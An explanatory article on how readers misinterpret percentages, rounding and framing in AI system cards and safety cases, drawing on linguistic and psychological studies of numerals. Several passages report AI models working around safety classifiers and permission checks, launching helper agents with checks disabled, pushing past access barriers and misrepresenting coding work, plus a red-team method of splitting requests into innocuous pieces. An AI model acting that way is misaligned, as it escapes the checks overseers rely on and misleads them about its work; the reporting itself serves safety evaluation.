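# How readers misread numerical claims in AI safety cases and model cards

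## How AI safety documents state quantities

Companies that build large AI models publish safety reports full of numbers, such as the share of harmful requests a model handled safely, how often it broke rules while doing office work, and how much it improved on its predecessor. Most readers can't rerun the tests, so they have to work out what happened from a sentence or a table cell. Some readers take a figure like "99%" as exact, some take it as a guaranteed minimum, and others take it as a forecast of what the public will encounter. Linguists, statisticians and psychologists of risk have each studied part of why this happens, mostly with examples unrelated to AI.

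### Model cards, system cards and safety cases

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, the first of these documents, in 2019. It was to be a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses and test results. Developers still use the name for small systems. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a model card for one image classifier among system cards.

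A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model release, describing the model's test results and safeguards. OpenAI describes its card for the GPT-5.6 models as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce their safety risks before deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model released with two levels of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long and opens with a four-page summary. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside firms for others. It also publishes risk reports covering all its models on a separate schedule, and each new system card explains what the new model changes in the latest risk report.

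*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the model cannot perform X harmful capability". Evidence is test results and other data, and the argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. For example, a model's failure on all of 200 hacking tasks might be evidence for the claim that it cannot help criminals break into company networks. The argument would have to give reasons for thinking that the tasks resemble what criminals would try, and that the testers elicited the model's best performance. A safety case has to include this reasoning, which a system card may leave to the reader.

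According to Lee and colleagues, developers use safety cases to show that they designed and tested with the risks in mind, regulators use them to check compliance before approval, and auditors use them to hold a developer to account from one version to the next. System cards have a wider mix of readers. Anthropic ties its risk evaluations to a compliance framework that it wrote for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act's code of practice on general-purpose models, which gives officials and lawyers a reason to read the results. Businesses that build products on a model need to know which risks they must guard against themselves, and Anthropic uses the card to urge them to add their own safety instructions. Journalists read the cards too. In *GPT-6 Astra*, a piece for the trade site eWeek, Gonzales (2026) judged OpenAI's safety disclosures more consequential than the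 gains the company had announced.

### How testers arrive at a harmless response rate

The harmless response rate is the percentage of harmful test prompts that a model responds to without facilitating the harm. Anthropic measures it with single messages that ask for something harmful or clearly violate its usage policy. The prompts cover 16 policy areas, including illegal substances and targeted violence, in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. A grader marks whether each response facilitated the harm. Graders can be language models, which OpenAI reports using in an addendum to its GPT-5 system card. Anthropic prints a margin of error after the rate, marked with "±".

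The procedure gave two results for Fable 5.1. The rate was 94.67% (± 0.73%) when testers reached the model through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, with no further instructions. It was 99.53% (± 0.08%) with the setup of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, where a system prompt (standing instructions that the company places ahead of the user's message) includes safety guidance. The same model failed about eleven times as often through the API as it did with the claude.ai setup. Neither result includes the additional safeguards that Anthropic runs in production, such as probes that monitor for misuse in real time.

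Such a figure depends on several grading decisions that readers can't see from the percentage alone. Anthropic counts a response as harmless if it refuses or safely redirects the user, so a reply that steers someone toward treatment can pass. A response can also fail despite a partial refusal. In one scenario, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then described in detail how to make an injection safer, which Anthropic gives as an example of the pattern behind the lower API score. Anthropic deliberately grades conservatively to see as many kinds of failure as it can, and many of the responses that failed had actively discouraged drug use.

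The overall rate also combines very different subjects. Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release, scored 96.34% on the API, 1.67 points higher. Most of that gap came from one subject, illegal substances.

The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sounds similar. It is the safe completion rate, which depends on whether the model's response and actions broke OpenAI's policies. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Scores on such a test can look alarming. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, has a table in which the model GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.997 for nonviolent illicit behavior and 0.765 for gore. Ranking the two companies by that 0.765 and Anthropic's 94.67% would mean comparing the score for one category of a hard test with the average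 of sixteen scores from a different test.

### The forms a published figure takes

Once testers have a result, someone has to decide how to print it. The two companies' September 2026 cards contain at least six forms.

| Form | Example | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 5% of test runs | OpenAI |
| Rounded | Fable 5.1 scored "almost two percentage points" below Opus 5 (the gap was 1.67) | Anthropic |
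| Precise | GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads | OpenAI |
| One-sided | Certain kinds of misconduct occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" | Anthropic |
| Zero or 100% | Fable 5.1 refused 0% of benign test prompts on the API | Anthropic |
| Ratio | GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misrepresenting its coding work "exceeds that of Astra by 4x" | OpenAI |

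A bare numeral is a number with no qualifying word. A modified numeral comes with a word or phrase that makes it a limit or an approximation, such as "fewer than" or "almost". A bare numeral can also be precise, as 99.79% is.

The one-sided figure, "fewer than 0.01%", describes behavior that Anthropic's monitoring caught when its own staff used Mythos 5.1. In rare cases the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and in very rare cases it launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. The figure means that these cases made up fewer than one in 10,000 completions (single outputs of the model). It gives only an upper limit, so the rate could be one in 11,000 or one in ten million.

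Writers can usually state the same result in more than one form, and the form changes the impression it gives. OpenAI reports that robustness to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% for the earlier model to 99.79% for Astra. That is a gain of about three and a half percentage points. It is also a fall in the failure rate from 3.77% to 0.21%, roughly an eighteenth of the earlier rate. A ratio alone also hides the underlying rates. "4x" could describe a fall from 40% to 10% or from 0.4% to 0.1%, which would matter very differently to a customer.

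### What readers add to the words

Readers usually infer more than a sentence strictly means. The British philosopher of language Paul Grice gave the standard account of how they do this in lectures at Harvard in 1967, which appeared in print in 1975 as "Logic and Conversation". Grice proposed that hearers assume a speaker is cooperative, or trying to serve the purpose of the conversation. He described cooperation in four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). Speakers often break these maxims, but Grice argued that hearers interpret what they hear by assuming the speaker is following them at some deeper level.

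The simplest case involves the words "some" and "all". A manager asks how a safety test went, and a tester who has read every response answers, "Some of the responses were harmful." The manager concludes that some were not harmful.

1. Taken literally, "some" means at least one. The tester's sentence would be true even if every response had been harmful.
2. The tester could have said "All of the responses were harmful". That sentence is stronger, because whenever it is true the sentence with "some" is true as well, and the reverse does not hold. It is no longer, and the manager would obviously want to know.
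3. A cooperative speaker who knew the stronger sentence to be true would have used it.
4. The tester did not use it. So the tester either knows it to be false or does not know whether it is true.
5. The tester has read every response and must know. The stronger sentence is therefore false, and not all of the responses were harmful.

When a tester reports that some responses were harmful, a manager may conclude that not all of them were. Linguists call this conclusion a scalar implicature. The hearer infers that a stronger statement is false, or that the speaker does not know whether it is true, because the speaker did not make it. "Scalar" refers to the scale of strength that runs from "some" through "most" to "all". The conclusion is not part of what "some" means, since the tester could add "in fact, all of them were" without self-contradiction, but not "in fact, none were". It also depends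 on what the hearer believes about the speaker. If the manager knew that the tester had read only half of the responses, the manager could conclude only that the tester does not know whether all of them were harmful.

Readers can apply the same reasoning to safety documents. Anthropic reports that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, a jailbreak being a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. "No jailbreak of any severity" would have been a stronger claim, so a Gricean reader infers that Anthropic found less severe ones. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent roughly 74 hours attacking the model's cybersecurity safeguards and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that one was permitted repair work and that the other ten consisted of requests its policy allows, because the attackers had split each task into pieces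 that looked defensive or educational. Four of those ten ended in a working exploit, each time with the help of a second, weaker model. Whether these were minor jailbreaks depends on how "jailbreak" is defined, which readers can't work out from the word "critical".

The assumption of a cooperative speaker is less reliable here than between colleagues. A developer is selling the product it reports on, and may have good reasons to withhold some facts, such as exactly how a safeguard works. It also writes for officials, customers and researchers at once, who want different information. Its silence on a stronger claim is therefore weaker evidence than the tester's silence was.

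### What counts as a misreading

A misreading is a gap between what a reader concludes and what the evidence supports. If a developer overstates a result, a reader who believes exactly what the developer meant has still misread it. A misreading can leave the reader with too much confidence in a model or too little.

Some misreadings come from the wording. When OpenAI writes that one rate "exceeds" another "by 4x", most people will probably understand that the first is four times the second. Read strictly, the phrase means that the first is five times the second, because the difference between them is four times the second.

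Other misreadings come from inferring why the writer chose particular words. In the overview of its Astra card, OpenAI reports that the new model drew "roughly half as many" flags for serious misconduct as its predecessor in a simulation of internal coding work. Much later in the card, it gives a more precise figure of approximately 53% fewer. The difference matters little here, but a reader who inferred from the overview that OpenAI had no more precise figure would be wrong.

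The last source of misreading is generalizing from a test result to how the model behaves elsewhere. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra went beyond its authorized target in "0% of cases" on a test that gave it very hard or impossible tasks. A reader can understand this figure, infer nothing extra from its wording, and still wrongly conclude that Astra does not overstep. OpenAI cautions in the system card that a zero on its test of this behavior "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary". The test used two planted services and unusually difficult hacking problems. In another test in the same card, Astra met access errors and similar barriers during office work and tried to get past them in 19% of runs.

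The three are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. A better word can correct a fault of meaning, and explaining why the writer rounded a number can prevent a false inference, but neither can provide evidence about untested situations.

One sentence can combine all of these errors. A customer who sees Anthropic's 99.53% might tell a colleague that Claude is known to refuse exactly 99.53% of the dangerous requests people send it. "Refuse" is wrong because the measure also counts safe redirection. "Exactly" is wrong because, despite the two decimal places, the figure is an estimate with ± 0.08% printed beside it. "People send it" is wrong because the figure comes from a set of test prompts, not the public's actual requests. A colleague who looked up the 94.67% instead, and concluded that Anthropic's products give dangerous help in response to about one dangerous request in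 nineteen, would overestimate the risk, because that test ran without the production safeguards and used a grader set to fail borderline answers.

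## Whether "99%" means exactly, at least or at most 99%

Readers can take "The model refused 99% of harmful requests" to mean that it refused exactly 99%, at least 99% or at most 99% of them. Linguists have disagreed since the 1970s about which of these a number means on its own and which ones people infer from context.

The disagreement affects what critics can accuse a developer of. Suppose a company writes that its model "complied with 1% of harmful requests" when its own test found 3%. The sentence is false if "1%" means exactly 1%, but true if it means at least 1%, because a model that complied with 3% of the requests also complied with 1% of them. In that case, the company's fault is withholding the larger number.

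### "Three hits" and "has to get three hits"

Kennedy and Syrett (2019), in *Numerals denote degree quantifiers*, illustrate the problem with two sentences about a baseball player. "Mookie got three hits" normally conveys that he got exactly three, while "Mookie has to get three hits to win the batting title" normally conveys a minimum, since he would still win with four. An account of "three" has to explain why only the first sentence conveys an upper limit.

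Laurence Horn's account, from his 1972 dissertation, treats number words the same way as "some". "Three" means at least three, and the upper limit is a scalar implicature. A hearer told "Mookie got three hits" concludes that he did not get four, because the speaker could have made the stronger statement "Mookie got four hits" and didn't. By the same reasoning, a hearer told "Mookie has to get three hits" concludes that he doesn't have to get four, though he is free to.

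Bart Geurts pointed out in 2006 that Horn's account gets one kind of sentence wrong. Suppose Mookie has to get three hits to finish with a batting average of precisely .345. A fourth hit would push the average too high, so he needs exactly three. Horn's account implies only that he needs at least three and does not need four, which would permit a fourth hit. Geurts takes the exact meaning as basic and derives the "at least" meaning from it, so a number in a requirement can have either meaning, depending on context.

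On Richard Breheny's 2008 account, number words have only an exact meaning, and readers infer any other reading from background knowledge. *Exploring the processing costs of the exactly and at least readings* (Spychalska, Kontinen and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with the sentence "To pass the course one needs to write two essays." On this account, the sentence literally requires exactly two essays, but readers take two as a minimum because they know that courses usually set one and that nobody objects to a third essay. Breheny treats plain statements similarly. *What Exactly do Numbers Mean?* (Huang, Spelke and Snedeker, 2013) gives the example of a man with five chairs in his office who says he has two chairs when a colleague needs to borrow two. On Breheny's account, he is talking about exactly two chairs, the pair that the request made relevant, rather than all five.

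Christopher Kennedy gets the exact meaning from a maximality operator, which picks out the largest number that meets a condition. "Three" means that this largest number is three. For the plain statement, the condition is that there is a group of n hits that Mookie got:

max{n : Mookie got n hits} = 3

A player with three hits also has a group of two hits and a group of one, but no group of four. The largest n is therefore three, and the sentence means exactly three without any implicature. In a requirement, the operator can apply either to the whole requirement or only to what is inside it:

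- Winning the title: max{n : in every outcome where he wins, Mookie gets n hits} = 3
- Finishing at .345: in every outcome where he does so, max{n : Mookie gets n hits} = 3

The formula for the title sets a minimum of three hits, since Mookie wins with three, four or five but never with fewer. The formula for the .345 average requires exactly three.

Benjamin Spector derives the same two readings differently. He takes "three" to mean "at least three" but argues that grammar can add a silent operator, roughly equivalent to "only", at different points in a sentence. Sentences with numerals are therefore ambiguous, although people strongly prefer the reading with the operator in a plain statement.

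| Account | Basic meaning of "three" | "got three hits" | "has to get three hits" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horn | At least three | Exact, by implicature | Minimum only |
| Geurts | Exactly three, with "at least" derived from it | Exact preferred | Minimum or exact |
| Breheny | Exactly three | Exact | Exact, with a minimum inferred from background knowledge |
| Kennedy | The largest number is three | Exact | Minimum or exact, depending on where the operator applies |
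| Spector | At least three, plus an optional silent "only" | Exact strongly preferred | Minimum or exact, depending on where "only" applies |

All five accounts predict that people will usually take "got three hits" to mean exactly three. They differ over whether the upper limit depends on trusting the speaker. On Horn's account, a reader who doubts that a developer would volunteer a worse figure has no good reason to think "complied with 1%" rules out 3%. On Breheny's and Kennedy's accounts, the literal meaning of "1%" rules out 3%, whether or not the reader trusts the developer.

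### Experiments with small numbers

Huang, Spelke and Snedeker designed a test to give hearers no reason to draw an implicature. They showed Harvard undergraduates two open boxes and a covered one, and asked for "the box with two fish". In the key trials, one open box held one fish and the other held three or five. "The box" implies that only one box fits. If "two" means at least two, the box with three or five fish fits, and the students don't need to consider the covered one. Every student in these trials chose the covered box.

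The same test with "some" gave the opposite result. Students had to pick the box in which Cookie Monster had some of the cookies. He had none of the cookies in one open box and all of them in the other, and a third box was covered. Students chose the box where he had all the cookies 87% of the time and the covered box 13% of the time. With no reason to draw an implicature, people accepted "all" as a case of "some" but did not accept three as a case of "two".

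Only ten students saw each arrangement, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance. A stronger objection is that adults know the counting sequence so well that they might draw the number implicature automatically. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the number test with ten children, aged about two and a half to three and a half, who knew what "one" and "two" meant but not "three". These children could hardly reason that the speaker would have said "three". They chose the covered box in 95% of the critical trials.

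Panizza, Chierchia and Clifton (2009), in *On the role of entailment patterns and scalar implicatures*, found evidence for Horn's view. They gave 50 Italian students a questionnaire in which each sentence came in two versions. One version stated that John has two cars in the garage and will park a motorcycle in the courtyard. The other was almost the same but began "If John has two cars in the garage". Students ticked either "exactly two cars" or "at least two cars", and chose "exactly" 78% of the time for the statement and 49% for the if-clause. The share dropped similarly for sentences about "every girl", from 55% when the sentence stated that every girl has two older brothers to 27% when it was about every girl *who* has two older brothers.

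Panizza and colleagues explain the drop by how informative each reading is. The statement "John has exactly two cars" is more informative than "John has at least two cars". In an if-clause the order reverses, because a rule for everyone with at least two cars applies to more people than a rule for those with exactly two. The "not all" implicature of "some" also tends to disappear in if-clauses, which suggested to them that the upper limit of a numeral is an implicature too.

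In their second experiment, Panizza and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 54 people reading such sentences. On one measure, which includes glances back at the previous word, readers spent 14 milliseconds longer on the numeral in statements than in if-clauses. The researchers attribute the extra time to adding an upper limit. On some trials the next line mentioned "a third car", which makes sense only if there were exactly two cars before. Readers then returned to the numeral more often after an if-clause (33% of trials) than after a statement (26%), as though they still had to add the upper limit.

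The questionnaire does not prove Horn right. Panizza and colleagues suspect that people who think numerals are ambiguous could explain the results in the same way, with readers choosing whichever meaning is more informative. The reading times support Horn more directly, but the difference is only 14 milliseconds, and research on memory supports the opposite view. Singh (2019), in *Context, Content, and the Occasional Costs of Implicature Computation*, discusses experiments by Marty, Chemla and Spector in which people interpreted sentences while holding other material in memory. When they had more to remember, people were less likely to read "some" as "not all" and more likely to read numerals as exact. If the exact reading took extra reasoning, the memory load should have made it rarer.

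Sun and Breheny (2022), in *The role of alternatives in the interpretation of scalars and numbers*, later tested the implicature account by changing the question. They recruited 40 English speakers online and kept the answers of 35. Participants read sentences such as "Four chairs are in the room". In one block they judged whether the speaker thinks it is not true that *five* chairs are in the room. In another they judged whether the speaker could think there are five. The "not true" wording suggests that the larger number matters to the conversation, which should make participants more likely to draw an implicature.

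When the question contained that hint, people inferred an upper limit somewhat more often from "some" and "possible", although neither difference was statistically significant by itself, and significantly less often from numbers. People accepted in only 4% of answers that a speaker who mentioned four chairs could think there were five. Sun and Breheny conclude that people strongly favor exact readings of numbers but do not reach them by ruling out a stronger alternative.

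Not everyone shares the preference. Spychalska and colleagues had 45 German speakers judge sentences like "Three pictures contain balls" when five pictures did. Thirty consistently called such sentences false and fifteen consistently called them true. Brain recordings showed a distinctive response to these sentences in the thirty who read the number exactly, but not in the other fifteen. Spychalska and colleagues argue that numerals are ambiguous between "exactly" and "at least".

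Research on Spanish points more firmly to the exact reading. Villaseñor García and Gil Carrillo (2021), in *Pragmatic and grammatical factors affecting the interpretation of number terms*, report that speakers preferred it even in contexts designed to suggest a minimum or a maximum. They also describe an earlier experiment that used invented nouns and a fictional planet so that participants could not rely on background knowledge. Those participants strongly rejected the "at least" reading, even in sentences where linguistic theory allows it.

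On balance, the experiments count against Horn's original account, mainly because of the children who could not yet have known the stronger alternative. They do not show whether the exact or the ambiguous account is right. Kennedy and Syrett similarly report that most researchers now treat the upper limit as part of the meaning but disagree about how it gets there.

### A result of 99% and a requirement of 99%

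"The model refused 99% of harmful requests" reports a result, while "The model must refuse 99% of harmful requests" states a requirement. A customer who wrote the requirement into a contract would not reject a model for refusing 99.6%. Everyone involved knows that refusing more harmful requests is better, so they read 99% as a minimum. In Kennedy's terms, 99 is the largest percentage that every acceptable model reaches.

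Even young children understand that a number in a requirement can be a minimum or a maximum. Kennedy and Syrett describe an experiment by Julien Musolino in which four- and five-year-olds heard about a troll throwing hoops at a pole. In one version, the troll had to put two hoops on the pole to win a coin. In the other, he could miss two and still win. The children correctly took "had to put two" as a minimum and "could miss two" as a maximum.

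A permission sets a maximum. "The model may comply with 1% of harmful requests" allows at most 1%, which is the same standard as "must refuse 99%". Conditions tend to work like requirements, which set a minimum. A company might write, "If the model refuses 99% of harmful requests, we will release it." Panizza and colleagues' results suggest that many people would read the 99% as "at least 99%", and knowing what release conditions are for would lead more of them to do so.

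Documents often give a pass mark and then the score, so a reader who has just understood 99% as a minimum in the requirement may also read it as a minimum in the result. The man with five chairs told a colleague who needed two that he had two, meaning that he had enough. Similarly, if a customer needs a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests, "It refused 99%" can mean that it passed. A summary in the present tense, such as "The model refuses 99% of harmful requests", makes this misreading easier because product specifications use the same wording. No experiment has tested whether readers of safety documents misread results in this way.

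Reading "99%" as "at least 99%" does little harm if the reader applies it only to the test. A model that refused exactly 99% of the prompts did refuse at least 99% of them, although the minimum would be false if the developer had rounded 98.6% up to 99%. The serious error is to treat the minimum as a promise, because a test score, unlike a contract, does not oblige the developer to keep the rate above 99%. If a business took Anthropic's 99.53% for the claude.ai setup as a guaranteed minimum and then built on the API, where the same model scored lower, it would be relying on a promise that Anthropic had not made.

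### The same result as "complied with 1%"

Suppose a model either refuses or complies with each harmful prompt in a test. "Refused 99%" and "complied with 1%" then describe the same result only to a reader who takes both numbers as exact.

| Reading | Harmful responses if the model "refused 99%" | Harmful responses if the model "complied with 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100 | 100 |
| Lower-bound | 100 or fewer | 100 or more |
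| Upper-bound | 100 or more | 100 or fewer |

If a model is tested on 10,000 harmful requests, a reader who takes percentages to mean "at least" will read "refused 99%" as at most 100 harmful responses. The same reader will read "complied with 1%" as at least 100 harmful responses, and possibly as many as 10,000.

Psychologists have argued over the same asymmetry in the Asian disease problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between two programs. In one version, the certain program will save 200 people, and the risky program has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other version, 400 people will die under the certain program, and the risky program's odds are the same. In the original experiment, 72% chose the certain program when told it would save 200 people,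 but only 22% did when told 400 would die. Psychologists call this a framing effect and usually treat it as irrational, because if 400 of the 600 people die, 200 are saved.

Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, argues that saving 200 of 600 people is equivalent to letting 400 die only if participants read the numbers as exact. In an experiment published in 2014, he gave people a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region and then asked how they had understood "200" or "400". Of those who answered, 64% chose "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". Saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so a person who reads the numbers that way can sensibly prefer the certain program when it is described by lives saved and reject it when it is described by deaths. Mandel found the framing effect only among people who had chosen "at least".

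The wording around the number changed how people read it. When the description of the certain program gave both outcomes, with 200 people saved and 400 not saved, the share of participants who read "200" as "at least 200" fell to 24%, and the share who read it as "exactly 200" rose to 59%. In another experiment, 71% of participants who were told there were only 200 doses of vaccine read "200 people will be saved" as "at most 200".

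Mandel's explanation of the framing effect is less well supported than his findings about interpretation. It implies that adding the word "exactly" should remove the effect or greatly weaken it. In his own test with the original wording, 58% chose the certain program when it was described by how many people would be saved, and 26% when it was described by how many would die. With "exactly" added, the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but with about 38 people in each condition the change was not statistically significant. In *Exactly* (2013), Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the test with about 98 people in each condition and found a strong framing effect with "exactly" included. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in class demonstrations for years. In two of those years combined, 63% of 250 students chose the certain program when it would save exactly 200 people,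 and 25% chose it when exactly 400 would die.

Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin reached a similar conclusion in 2016. They used instructions, worked examples and quizzes to teach participants that if 200 of 600 people live, the other 400 die. Participants who understood this still showed the framing effect.

The framing effect therefore does not require lower-bound readings, though they may add to it for some people. The replications do not contradict Mandel's 64%, because they measured what people chose, not how they understood the numbers. They also imply that reading a figure as exact does not protect anyone from its framing. Someone who knows that "refused 99%" and "complied with 1%" describe the same test may still find one of them more reassuring.

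### Predictions for readers of a refusal rate

None of these experiments used percentages. The share of people who took a number to mean "at least" that many also varied widely across tasks.

| Experiment | What people read or heard | Share choosing "at least" |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A request for the box with two fish | 0% of adults |
| Sun and Breheny | "Four chairs are in the room" | 4% |
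| Panizza and colleagues | A statement that John has two cars, or that every girl has two older brothers | 22% and 45% |
| Spychalska and colleagues | "Three pictures contain balls", when five did | 33% |
| Mandel | A forecast that 200 of 600 people would live or 400 would die | 64% |

The results vary partly because the studies asked different questions. Sun and Breheny counted only people who accepted that the speaker might have a larger number in mind, while Panizza and colleagues made everyone choose between two labels. Mandel's numbers were forecasts, and a forecaster might well give a minimum. A refusal rate counts what has already happened, so it is more like the chairs and the cars. But it is more like Mandel's problem in another way, because 99% is a share of a known total and leaves the other 1% unmentioned.

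Developers also print refusal rates in digits, whereas most of the experiments used number words. Noveck, Fogel and colleagues (2022), in *When eleven does not equal 11*, suggest that people read digits more exactly than words. They had French speakers judge whether numbers were smaller or larger than 12. People who saw the words took longer over "onze" (eleven) than over "treize" (thirteen), after adjusting for how quickly they recognized each number. Noveck and colleagues had predicted this on the theory that a number word has no firm upper limit, so readers must do extra work to be sure that eleven is below twelve. People who saw "11" and "13" showed no such difference, but neither did people who heard the words, although the theory predicted that they would. With only twelve people in each group, this is weak evidence that readers take "99%" more exactly than "three".

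The best-supported prediction is that the surrounding sentence will change how people read the number. Nearly everyone will read "must refuse 99%" as a minimum, and people should be more likely to read the number as exact when a document gives both the refusals and the failures than when it gives only the refusals. Most people will probably read a plain result of 99% as exact, and a minority will read it as "at least 99%", though this is less certain. These experiments don't establish how large that minority is, and they provide no direct evidence that readers turn results into guarantees.

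Upper-bound readings of a plain result should be rare. Only 6% of Mandel's participants chose "at most" when nothing in the story suggested a limit, and Spychalska and colleagues doubt that simple statements have this reading. A skeptic who takes "refused 99%" to mean "99% at best" is probably judging the developer and its test rather than interpreting the numeral. The same skeptic would take "complied with 1%" to mean at least 1%, which is also the lower-bound reading of the words.

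## How rounding and decimal places change the reading

If a model handles 98.6% of test prompts safely, its developer may report the score as 99%. The developer means "about 99%", but a reader could take the figure as exact. If the developer reported 98.6%, few readers would suspect rounding, although that figure is probably rounded too. Psychologists have found that people take extra digits as a sign that a speaker is sure of the facts.

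### Why "100 meters" sounds less exact than "103 meters"

People often say things that are slightly false without misleading anyone. Lasersohn (1999), in *Pragmatic Halos*, gives the example of saying that Mary arrived at three o'clock when she arrived fifteen seconds after three. On his account "three o'clock" names a single instant, so the sentence is literally false, but it is close enough to the truth for most purposes. An expression's pragmatic halo contains its literal value and any others that differ from it only in ways people can ignore in that context, ordered by how close they are to the literal value. Words like "exactly", which Lasersohn calls slack regulators, shrink the halo.

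How much imprecision people can ignore depends on what they need the information for. Lasersohn imagines attackers waiting for a town to fall asleep. They can treat the townspeople as asleep if a few insomniacs are still up, but not if the few people awake are lookouts. Similarly, a journalist comparing chat services might not care whether a model scored 98.6% or 99%. An engineer estimating how many harmful responses a second filter must catch would care, because a 1.4% failure rate means 40% more harmful responses than a 1% rate.

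Halos alone don't explain why a speaker can say "five hundred people" when there were 489, but not "489 people" when there were 500. In *On the pragmatics of pragmatic slack*, Lauer criticizes Lasersohn for leaving out the pragmatic reasoning that lets speakers talk loosely and hearers accept it.

Krifka begins *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words* with a road sign near Zurich airport that warns of a stop sign in 103 meters. Visitors find it comically precise, though nobody would remark on a sign that gave the distance as 100 meters. Krifka explains this difference by proposing that hearers consider which other numbers the speaker could have used.

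Suppose someone reports a count between 1 and 100, and the hearer doesn't know whether the number is rounded. If the speaker says "thirty-eight", the hearer can rule out rounding, because a speaker giving a rough figure would have chosen the shorter "forty". If the speaker says "forty", the number could be exact or rounded. Rounding is the better guess unless the context calls for precision, because a rounding speaker would say "forty" for anything from about 36 to 44, while an exact speaker would say it only for 40.

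Krifka earlier assumed that people prefer approximate readings of numbers. He gave that up because someone selling a car for a thousand euros will not accept a little less from a buyer who argues that round numbers are approximate. His later account assumes only a preference for simple expressions. A simple expression need not be short. "Forty-five minutes" is longer than "forty minutes" but sounds more approximate, because three quarters of an hour is a familiar unit.

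Linguists use the term "granularity" for the spacing between the values a speaker is choosing among. Cummins, Sauerland and Solt (2012) illustrate it in *Granularity and scalar implicature in numerical expressions* with the distance from Amsterdam to Vienna. "1000 km" suggests a scale marked every 100 km, so it conveys 1000 km give or take 50. "965 km" suggests a scale marked every kilometer, so it conveys 965 km give or take half a kilometer.

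A reader who sees "99%" can conclude that the writer was using whole percentages or something finer, because rounding to the nearest ten would have given 100%. The reader can't tell whether the result was 98.6% rounded up or 99.0% to begin with.

### The range of failure rates behind "99%"

A success rate reported as 99%, rounded to the nearest whole number, could be anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5%. That range is narrow, but it means the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, a threefold difference. Near the middle of the scale, rounding changes the failure rate by a much smaller proportion.

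| Printed success rate | Failure rates it covers | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% to 50.5% | 1.02 |
| 90% | 9.5% to 10.5% | 1.11 |
| 99% | 0.5% to 1.5% | 3 |
| 99.5% | 0.45% to 0.55% | 1.22 |
| 99.53% | 0.465% to 0.475% | 1.02 |
| 100% | 0% to 0.5% | No limit |

In a test with 10,000 harmful prompts, a model that scored "99%" might have given anywhere from about 50 to nearly 150 harmful responses. A rounded score of "100%" could mean anywhere from none to nearly 50. Each extra decimal place narrows the range of possible failure rates, which makes a large difference near 100%.

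### Calculating how a listener reads a round number

*Nonliteral understanding of number words* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2014) turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation using a rational speech act model, in which a listener reasons about a speaker who reasons about a listener who takes everything literally. The full model also includes the speaker's attitude, which explains why someone who says a kettle cost $10,000 probably means only that it was expensive. Without the speaker's attitude, the model has three formulas.

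The literal listener takes the uttered number u to be the true value s:

L₀(s | u) = 1 if s = u, and 0 otherwise

The speaker has a goal g, which is to convey either the exact value or a rounded one. With the exact goal, g(s) is s itself. With the approximate goal, g(s) is s after rounding. The speaker prefers numbers that would give the literal listener the right value of g(s), and also prefers numbers with a low cost C(u), such as short ones:

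S₁(u | s, g) ∝ [sum of L₀(s′ | u) over all s′ with g(s′) = g(s)] × e^(−C(u))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Many versions of the model include a rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the speaker picks the best option. Setting it to 1 gives the formula above.

The pragmatic listener works backward from the number to the true value, without knowing the speaker's goal:

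L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × [sum over g of P(g) × S₁(u | s, g)]

Here P(s) is how likely each true value was before the speaker said anything, and P(g) is how likely each goal was.

Suppose a model's true harmless response rate is 98.6%, 99.0% or 99.4%, with equal probability. The developer can print "98.6", "99" or "99.4", and is equally likely to want to give the exact rate or the nearest whole number. Printing "99" has a penalty of 0 and printing either decimal has a penalty of 1, so "99" gets a weight of e⁰ = 1 and each decimal gets a weight of e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37.

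An exact developer always prints the true rate, so it prints "99" only when the rate is 99.0%. A rounding developer counts all three rates as 99, so its choice of what to print depends only on cost. It prints "99" with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 0.37 + 0.37) ≈ 0.576 and each of the two decimals with probability 0.212. A reader who sees "99" can use these probabilities to compare the three possible rates.

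| True rate | Chance that an exact developer prints "99" | Chance that a rounding developer prints "99" | Total | Reader's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.6% | 0 | 0.576 | 0.576 | 21% |
| 99.0% | 1 | 0.576 | 1.576 | 58% |
| 99.4% | 0 | 0.576 | 0.576 | 21% |

The last column divides each total by the sum of all three, 2.728. The same calculation for "98.6" gives totals of 1.212 for a true rate of 98.6% and 0.212 for each of the other two rates, so the reader is 74% sure that the rate is exactly 98.6%. The difference between 58% and 74% comes entirely from the numbers' different costs. If all three had the same cost, both probabilities would be 67%.
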